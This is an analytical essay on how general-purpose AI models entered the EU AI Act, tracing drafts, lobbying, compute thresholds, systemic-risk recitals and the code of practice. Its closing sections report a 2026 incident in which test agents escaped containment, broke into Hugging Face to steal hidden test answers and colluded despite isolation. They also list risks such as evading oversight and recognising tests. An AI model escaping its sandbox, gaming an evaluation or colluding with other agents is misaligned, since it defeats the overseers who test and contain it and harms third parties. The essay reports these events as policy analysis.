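The 2021 proposal would hardly have affected an app that makes fake nudes of real people. The app would have fallen outside all eight areas of Annex III, so its maker would have had none of the duties for high-risk systems. The rule on deepfakes required only that users disclose that an image was artificial, which would have done little for a woman whose colleagues were sharing a fake nude of her. The proposal also did not count people acting privately as users, so a teenager who made such pictures of a classmate would not have had to label them.

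Lawmakers appear to have added the ban to the list in response to incidents rather than expert foresight. An app called DeepNude had already offered the service in 2019, two years before the 2021 proposal, so nobody needed to predict the technology. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban either. Parliament and the Council added one in 2026, after users of the social network X had used its chatbot, Grok, during the winter to undress women and, in some cases, children in photographs.

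## How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

Under the Commission's proposal of April 2021, a company that sold a general text generator had almost no duties, whatever its customers did with the program. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 requires the same company to document its model and, if the model is among the most capable, to look for and reduce the dangers it poses. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the finished act, the first draft did not cover such models, and they were added because generative AI spread rapidly.

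On this account, the turning point was 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But one set of officials had drafted binding duties for general-purpose AI six months earlier, and national governments had agreed on their joint position twelve days before the release. For the maker of a text generator with no stated purpose, the duties changed with almost every version:

| Text | Duties of the maker |
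|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No rule on general-purpose AI; chatbots must identify themselves as machines |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Explicit exemption |
| French draft, May 2022 | Five of the requirements for high-risk systems, with two ways out |
| Council position, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, once the Commission has specified how they apply |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | A separate set of duties for "foundation models" |
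| Spanish plan, October 2023 | Transparency for all models; outside testing and audits for the most capable |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, at first without sanctions |
| Deal, December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for all; risk duties for the most capable |

### A system without a purpose

Slovenia held the Council's six-month rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, so its officials wrote the compromise drafts. On 29 November they circulated a first partial draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), with a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. The article concerned systems that recognise speech and images, generate sound and video, answer questions or translate. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying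 recital, under which such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Since most duties in the AI Act depended on intended purpose, selling or using a general-purpose system would not trigger them.

This was a small case of what Sheila Jasanoff called ontological surgery. The officials decided what kind of thing a text generator was, and its legal treatment followed from that. Their reason, given a week earlier in the Council of the EU's progress report on the *Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), was that a company might build general-purpose technology into another system, and the original maker could hardly influence whether that system complied. They did not say the technology was harmless or its dangers remote.

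Article 52a placed the provider's duties on anyone who used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose or built it into a product with such a purpose. In the example of the personnel manager who pastes 200 CVs into a text generator, the 2021 proposal had left it unclear whether the employer took on these duties. Under the Slovenian draft it did, and it would have had to answer for training data it had never seen and could not obtain. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* found "lights and shadows" in the draft as a whole, and some gaps.

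### The French draft

France took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in January 2022, and its officials replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. The new articles appeared on 13 May 2022 in the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022). The officials wanted to divide responsibility more fairly between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build high-risk products on them.

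The decisive change was in Article 4b(6), under which the "intended purpose" of a general-purpose system now meant its *possible* use as a high-risk system or as part of one. A text generator that somebody might use to rank job applicants was therefore covered, even if its maker had never thought of recruitment. The maker would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, give customers instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The French officials left out the duties to keep logs and provide for human oversight, probably because these depend more on how the customer sets the system up. The maker would assess its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give companies further down the supply chain the information they needed.

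Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. So was any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to act against them.

The effect of this second exception would have depended on how courts read its conditions. A strict court could have held that the maker of a popular text generator always has reason to expect that someone will use it to process CVs, so the exception would hardly ever apply. A lenient court would have accepted a line in the manual as sufficient, which would have made the duties close to voluntary for companies with good legal advice.

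### The Council's position

The Czech officials who followed still proposed applying certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed measure under an existing law. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) would have required the Commission to first hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment, and then to take account of technical feasibility and market developments.

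This was a deferral, like Parliament's horizon of 10 to 15 years in the robotics resolution, but a better one, because it named the body that had to do the work. Its weakness was that the strength of the duties depended on a text nobody had written. In *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022), Creative Commons complained that developers faced considerable uncertainty in the meantime, and asked Parliament to do better, especially for open-source developers. On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's work on some points but said it was still "gravely troubled" by the overall direction.

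Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* dates the Council's agreement to 18 November. Ministers formally and unanimously adopted it on 6 December. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, but the rules on general-purpose AI had not changed since the Czech draft of late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

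### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's lobbying is unusually well documented because the journalist Billy Perrigo obtained the Commission's records through freedom of information requests. His *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) traces the lobbying back to June 2022, a month after the French draft, when three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. A Commission source remembered that they did not say what good regulation would look like.

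In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials at the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. OpenAI feared that the proposed wording would "inadvertently" capture all its general-purpose systems by default. This was an accurate reading of the French draft, since almost any text generator *may* be used for something on the high-risk list.

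OpenAI also made three specific requests. It wanted to drop an amendment that would have made generative systems high-risk if their text or images could be mistaken for human work, arguing that labelling duties were enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as writing job descriptions or drafting exam questions for a human to choose from. Finally, it wanted providers to be allowed to make quick safety updates to their systems without a new official assessment.

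Google and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use, not on the often larger companies that build the general system.

The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 matched much of what OpenAI had asked for. It left out both the amendment on human-looking output and earlier wording suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now thought that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions was very much what OpenAI had wanted.

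That is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence that it influenced the law. Other large companies were asking for the same things, and the Czech draft dates from the same month as the white paper, so the paper may have arrived too late to affect it. OpenAI also failed to keep its models out of the law. It supported Parliament's separate category for foundation models, whose rules were milder than those for high-risk systems but still binding.

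OpenAI kept talking to officials after ChatGPT's release. At a meeting on 31 March 2023, it demonstrated the program's safety features and explained that OpenAI learned by releasing models and adjusting them in response to how people used them. Staff also said that instructions could make the system refuse to explain how to make dangerous substances. Researchers had already shown that users could get round such refusals. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and then withdrew the remark.

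In these records, OpenAI and its allies argued mainly about who should carry the duties, and OpenAI never dismissed the dangers of general-purpose AI as science fiction.

### Opposite views of extinction, the same demand

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. Jaan Tallinn, the AI HLEG member who worried about human extinction, co-founded it. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

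Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, thought the letter was harmful. She and her co-authors on that paper replied that it concentrated on imaginary future dangers and ignored what companies were already doing to people. Within weeks, however, she asked the EU for the same legal change as the institute. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, called for the law to cover general-purpose AI during its development as well as its use. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

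Gebru's group based its argument entirely on harms that researchers had already observed. Language models had produced hate speech against minorities, and had memorised and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. The group argued that such faults come from the training data and the original developer's choices, so a customer who adapts the model inherits them and usually cannot inspect where they come from. Placing a duty only on the customer therefore leaves out the company that could fix the problem, and lets that company profit from uses for which it has no responsibility.

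The same reasoning led the group to criticize the opt-out that the Council had kept from the French draft. They expected people to ignore a disclaimer buried in the documentation, as they ignore privacy notices. They also thought a developer should check its data and design before release even if it did not know what customers would do with the system, because any faults would exist regardless of use.

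Twelve members of the European Parliament published an open letter on 17 April 2023 asking for rules on a wider range of powerful AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023), they wrote it after warnings that AI might become "dangerously powerful" and after a group of experts had called for the EU to widen its law. The members had heard from those giving the warnings and from the experts within a few weeks, and both groups recommended including general-purpose AI in the Act.

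In this case, concern about remote dangers did not displace concern about present ones, although Nordmann had feared it would. Legislators did not need to decide whether extinction was a realistic danger, because a duty to examine a model before release made sense either way.

The agreement did not extend to what the rules should contain. Gebru's group wanted a broad definition that would include ordinary statistical models, such as those that authorities could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. It warned against writing the law around chatbots, and against narrow benchmarks that would turn scrutiny into "a superficial checkbox exercise". People who mainly fear loss of control have little interest in models for allocating welfare and want the strictest rules for the few most capable models. The final deal put ordinary duties on all models and added more serious ones for the most capable.

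Some think tanks took up the concerns of both camps. In *Governing General Purpose AI*, Maham and Küspert (2023) sorted nine risks into three groups: unreliable models, deliberate misuse, and systemic risks. They illustrated these with both observable examples and scenarios, and wanted policymakers to consider the whole range. In *General Purpose AI*, former AI HLEG member Catelijne Muller (2023) noted that proposals in spring 2023 still ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the act completely to giving it a separate status.

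### Article 28b

Parliament gave foundation models a separate status, with new rules in Article 28b. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the lawyers' network GALA (2023). Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition: a model "trained on broad data at scale" that its developer designed to produce general output and that people can adapt to many different tasks.

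Under Article 28b, the developer had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not remove
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility", safety and cybersecurity
- reduce energy use
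- write technical documentation for the companies that build on the model
- register the model in an EU database

If the model generated text, images or other content, the developer also had to take precautions against illegal output and publish a summary of its use of copyrighted training material.

The vocabulary came from several sources. Bias in data is a typical concern of Gebru's group, while "corrigibility" is a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system or switch it off. Parliament did not define corrigibility, so it is hard to say what a court would have required.

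Article 28b placed its duties on providers of foundation models. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out that users had no duties under the article, although other parts of the act could still apply to them, for instance if they turned a model into a high-risk system. The employer with the CVs and the developer of the text generator would each have had responsibilities. No earlier version of the act had clearly given responsibilities to both without an opt-out or a delay.

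### How much ChatGPT changed

French officials proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, and the governments agreed to the principle before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators had also begun to consider machines that pass for human writers before the release, and OpenAI was already objecting to an amendment on that subject in September 2022.

The French and Czech texts were about systems that somebody might use for a purpose on the high-risk list, so the law still did not cover dangers outside the list. Parliament's Article 28b, which came after the release, instead applied to the model itself, before anyone had built anything with it, and covered risks to democracy or the environment that no entry on the list described. Parliament also wrote the duties into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. In a later note, the Council of the EU's presidency (2023) observed that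 Parliament and the Council had looked at different parts of the chain but seemed to share the same concerns.

ChatGPT deserves much of the credit for that shift, since legislators could now try the technology themselves. If OpenAI had released it a year later, the act would still have contained a rule on general-purpose AI, but probably a weaker and vaguer one, like the Council's.

### Von der Leyen's speech

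On 13 September 2023, during the negotiations, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) told Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI. She then read out a sentence that hundreds of developers and academics had signed that May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had also signed it.

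Six years earlier, a committee of the same Parliament had cut a much more cautious warning from its robotics report. Von der Leyen justified her warning by the standing of the people who gave it, as Nevejans had done in 2016. Both arguments relied on authority, but von der Leyen's was stronger because the signatories included many of the people who were building the systems.

In her 2023 State of the Union speech, Ursula von der Leyen drew few legal conclusions from the warning about extinction from AI. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected and that the time to guide it was running out. She proposed an international panel on its risks and benefits, modelled on the UN's climate panel; voluntary commitments by companies before the AI Act applied; and access to European supercomputers for start-ups. She asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as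 it stood as soon as possible, and did not ask them to add extinction or loss of control to it.

### The plan for "very capable" models

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to merge the two positions. On 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue, its officials presented a plan in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All developers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate them and inform the companies that built on them. Before releasing a "very capable" model, a developer would also have to set up a system to assess and reduce risks, and outside testers vetted by a new AI Office would attack the model to find its weaknesses. After release, independent auditors would check the developer's compliance. The office could suspend a model as a last resort.

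The officials defined very capable models as those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Since nobody could measure such abilities reliably, they proposed to identify these models by the computing power used to train them. They admitted that knowledge of the possible systemic risks was still developing, so they wanted the developers to work out the details in a voluntary code.

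Parliament in 2017 and the Commission in 2021 had assumed that lawmakers should regulate only what they could foresee. The Spanish officials reversed this assumption by treating the lack of foresight as a reason to have rules. If nobody knows what a model can do, somebody has to find out before the public gets it. This also avoids Nordmann's objection, because the ignorance exists now, whatever happens later.

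### France, Germany and Italy

Several governments, including those of France and Germany, thought the law should deal with the risks of AI systems, not models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. In November the French, German and Italian governments set out this position in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which drew on a copy Reuters had seen. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

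In a passage that TechInformed quotes, the three governments argued on principle that the risks come from how people apply AI systems and are not inherent in the technology. They also objected to "un-tested norms".

The principle is partly true, since a model that ranks CVs unfairly does no harm until someone uses it to hire people. But the principle does not fit the cases that Gebru's group had collected. If a model has memorised a patient's medical file, the file is in the model whichever application reveals it, and customers cannot remove it. The norms were untested, as claimed, but so was self-regulation for these models, and a code without penalties would have been a poor test.

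Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) calls the governments' move a U-turn that endangered the whole act. All three had voted in December 2022 for the Council's position, which accepted that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI. Germany supported the text but attached a statement asking for improvements, which is printed in the Council of the EU's papers on the *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022). The governments could reply that the 2022 position concerned systems and that Parliament had since shifted the focus to models, but that difference does not explain why they now wanted to do without sanctions.

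Industry lobbying is a more likely explanation. Europe now had its own AI developers, chiefly Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and both pressed their governments for lighter rules. Mistral was founded in spring 2023, after the Council had agreed on its position. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs when French officials drafted Articles 4a to 4c. That draft would probably have exempted a company of Mistral's size, whereas Parliament's Article 28b had no exemption for small firms.

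There is less evidence about these two companies than about OpenAI, because no comparable set of official records documents what they asked for and when. The companies had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the timing is consistent with their having influenced ministers, but ministers may also have believed that Europe needed its own models and that early rules would prevent them. Critics were not persuaded, and on 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern.

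### The deal of December 2023

The Commission answered the three governments with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. On 28 November the Spanish presidency presented a version of it to the governments' ambassadors and assured them that it contained "only very limited obligations". The compromise dropped the vetted outside testers and independent auditors of the October plan. All developers would still have to evaluate and document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They could show compliance by following a code of practice. Model cards, which the three governments had wanted as the main instrument, appeared in a footnote, as a reminder to mention them in a recital.

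France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish approach when the ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The last round of talks began on 6 December. A draft of that date, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the computing-power threshold to a tenth of the November figure. It also exempted models under free and open-source licences from most duties if the developer published the model's parameters. These developers still had to meet the copyright duties and, if their models posed systemic risks, the extra duties for such models. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model in this way.

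Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Article 53 of the AI Act now contains the duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 contains those for models with systemic risk. The three governments got their codes, but as a way to comply with the law rather than a substitute for it. They did not get a regime without sanctions, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

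Emmanuel Macron still complained three days later that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. In February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 governments, including France's, approved the text.

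## Which dangers of AI models count as systemic

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, apply only to models "with systemic risk". The meaning of that phrase therefore largely determines which dangers developers of the most capable models must address.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

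*Recital 111*, which gives the legislators' reasons and is reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore drop out of the category without becoming weaker, if other companies' models overtake it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category would change with the state of the art, and perhaps also as society adapts to more advanced models.

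### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in an online edition that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives the wording in force. A model counts as having systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model has systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of such models.

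When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* starts with the model's size, the size or quality of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission also considers the model's reach, which it presumes to be high if the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular model could therefore qualify even if it is not among the most capable.

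Because capabilities are hard to measure, legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

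### Working out the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a short formula for the most common type of language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters.

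OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

The threshold is about 32 times the computation used to train GPT-3. To reach it with a model of the same size, OpenAI would have had to train on about 9.5 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower guideline for general-purpose models, 10²³ operations, so GPT-3 would still count as one.

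Training a small model can also take a lot of computation. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, some 40 per cent of GPT-3's total, although GPT-3 has almost 300 times as many parameters.

Developers can instead calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, so a company with 10,000 of these chips could cross the threshold in a little over three weeks.

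Fine-tuning counts towards the total, and so does generating private training data, including the samples the developer threw away. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30 per cent.

Nobody seems to have published a current count of the models above the threshold. The research institute Epoch AI had found more than 30 by June 2025. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on systemic risk assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

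### For and against measuring computation

The best argument for computation as a criterion is that a developer can estimate it before the model is finished, whereas the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release. A company also cannot reduce the computation it has already used, while under the 2021 proposal it could influence its own classification through what it wrote in the manual. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission preferred a single figure to a list of tasks or capabilities when it set the lower threshold of 10²³. The same reasoning supports the higher threshold.

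LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists more efficient training, distillation, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, as developments that undermine the training-compute threshold. More efficient training lets a developer match last year's best model with fewer operations. Distillation lets a small model acquire much of a larger model's ability while staying below the threshold, because the larger model's training does not count. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses while answering, although the code's drafters considered this important to a model's effects.

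The drafters themselves complained that the threshold covers too many models. They asked the Commission to raise or replace it, set up a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. A year later, the threshold in Article 51 was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Whether to raise the computing threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the problem is that nobody yet understands the newest models, only the leading ones matter, and the threshold should rise as they advance. If the problem is what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the model stays just as dangerous after better ones appear. Legislators defined systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, but they also presumed it for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As computation gets cheaper, more models will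 pass that amount without being among the most advanced.

Kristina Khutsishvili, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025) that legislators assumed without demonstrating it that capabilities cause systemic risk, and neglected the places where people use models and the institutions that supervise them. This is a fair criticism of the act's threshold, which measures only training compute. But she also writes that the act does not engage with alignment or control, though legislators named both in the recital that explains systemic risk.

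### Recital 110

The full wording is on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. Legislators began with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. They then listed dangers that "international approaches have so far identified":

- deliberate misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
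- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and discrimination
- disinformation and loss of privacy
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

In AI research, alignment means whether a system pursues what people want it to pursue. Legislators did not order the dangers by how well documented they were. Their list puts models that copy themselves directly before models that discriminate, although researchers had been recording discrimination by language models for years and had studied self-copying mainly in tests.

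Seven years earlier, Parliament's legal affairs committee had deleted a recital warning that people might lose control of AI. Recital 110 does not restore that warning, since it neither forecasts superhuman intelligence nor mentions the survival of the species. Its reference to models "training other models" does bring back part of the argument about self-improving AI that the AI HLEG cut from its guidelines. The recital does not mention artificial consciousness, which had worried Nathalie Nevejans and the AI HLEG.

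Legislators avoided vouching for each item themselves by crediting the list to "international approaches". The AI HLEG had similarly written in 2019 that "some" considered general AI a long-term concern, but unlike the legislators in 2024, it added that many others thought this unrealistic.

Recital 110 explains a term that the binding Article 55 depends on, though the recital itself creates no duty. No binding article accompanied the committee's 2016 warning.

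### The code of practice

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. Following it is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still show the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, that they comply with the act in some other way. They can also expect more requests for information. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers signed, but PPC Land reported that Meta would not.

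Independent experts led the drafting, and three working groups wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks who had become a prominent voice on loss of control, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, by then at Stanford University, chaired the group on how companies manage risks internally. As a member of the European Parliament in 2016, she had proposed deleting the recital about AI escaping human control.

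Everyone who signs the chapter must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
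- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each of the four, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. In an invented example for cyber offence, a model at a lower level can exploit a known flaw, and a model at a higher level can break into a defended company network unaided. The developer states which safeguards each level requires. It tests the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

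Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must review their framework at least once a year while a model is on the market. Parliament and the AI HLEG had named nobody to watch long-term risks, but the code makes each developer responsible for watching its own. The weakness is that developers choose the levels and make the forecasts themselves, and a company in a hurry has reason to place the next level further away.

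The signatories accept the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a possible harm. They also agree to consider current trends in research and adoption. Nordmann had accepted forecasts based on such trends, which people can check.

In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, the law professor Claudia Amodio argues that the EU rarely treats digital technology this way. In environmental law, she writes, uncertainty can be a reason to act, but in AI policy officials treat it as a passing problem that better data will solve. The code's safety chapter is a partial exception. She is also concerned that technical rule-making determines whose expertise matters and which harms regulators can see, and this concern applies more directly to the code.

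### The protest over fundamental rights

Risks to privacy, freedom of expression and other fundamental rights, including the risk of discrimination, are listed separately from the four. Developers must consult this longer list when they look for further systemic risks, and each developer decides whether any of them is systemic for its model. In March 2025, after the third draft, members of Parliament who had negotiated the act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

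Campaigners also complained about the procedure. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for developers. About 350 other organisations, from civil society, universities and European business, had less access. But Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

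The protesters could cite the act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3, which names fundamental rights, and recital 110, which names discrimination. The Commission had also described risks to fundamental rights as systemic. The drafters could cite the same definition, because it requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination seems to fail that condition, since a weak model can discriminate as much as a strong one. Neither reading is absurd, and the legislators could have prevented the dispute with clearer wording.

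The act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules on high-risk uses, but the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for software that screens job applicants until December 2027. Developers of new leading models have had to assess the risk of loss of control since August 2025. In 2021, the Commission listed hiring software as a high-risk use but not general text generators, so the duties apply in the reverse of the order in which officials first took the dangers seriously.

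### The scientists' letter of 2025

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". On 10 November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published their letter, which had more than 200 signatures a week later. The scientists also asked her to examine companies' claims about their products carefully and seek impartial evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

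They argued that the forecast came from the heads of technology companies, who needed such predictions to justify their spending. If the Commission's president repeated it without an independent check, they wrote, she would damage Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), two of the letter's defenders, Kris Shrishak of the Irish council and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, criticised what they called "policymaking by speculation". They pointed to a Commission plan that expected the next models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and to a strategy that encouraged organisations to consider AI first whenever they make decisions.

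The scientists were thus making Nordmann's complaint about unfounded futures again, this time against officials who promised too much rather than people who feared too much. Much of their field agreed with them. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that most academics doubted that simply enlarging existing language models would produce human-level AI.

Events in 2026 support von der Leyen's forecast more than the claim that it was baseless, and the strongest evidence Europe has is the break-in that summer. The scientists' point about method still holds, because an official who relies on the people selling a product should check what they say, even if they turn out to be right. Their letter is also no reason to oppose the rules on systemic risk, which depend on computation and tests and apply whether or not human-level AI is near.

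### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during a test of their hacking abilities and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web, they reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software that the company did not know about. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026).

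In July 2026, The Next Web described the break-in in the OpenAI case as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the hidden answers. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, investigated the case and reported in August that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had cooperated in the break-in.

The code's drafters had listed most of these elements a year earlier. Their possible sources of systemic risk included models that collude with other models, evade human oversight or recognise that they are being tested.

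It is less clear that OpenAI lost control in the code's sense. For a time nobody was directing the agents, but failing to direct a model is different from being unable to shut it down. OpenAI was responsible for the incident, because it told its software to practise hacking and enclosed it poorly. A sceptic could therefore call the incident ordinary negligence and argue that talk of "rogue" agents moves the blame from the company to the machine, as Noel Sharkey feared electronic persons would. But the behaviour was not ordinary, because badly enclosed software does not usually find an unknown flaw and use it to break into another company. Either way, the remedy begins with a duty on the developer to test its enclosure and report failures.

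### The scientific panel and the first enforcement

The Commission appointed the act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026. Its 60 independent experts serve for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities that ask for help. Their warnings can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, a role that none of the earlier advisory groups had.

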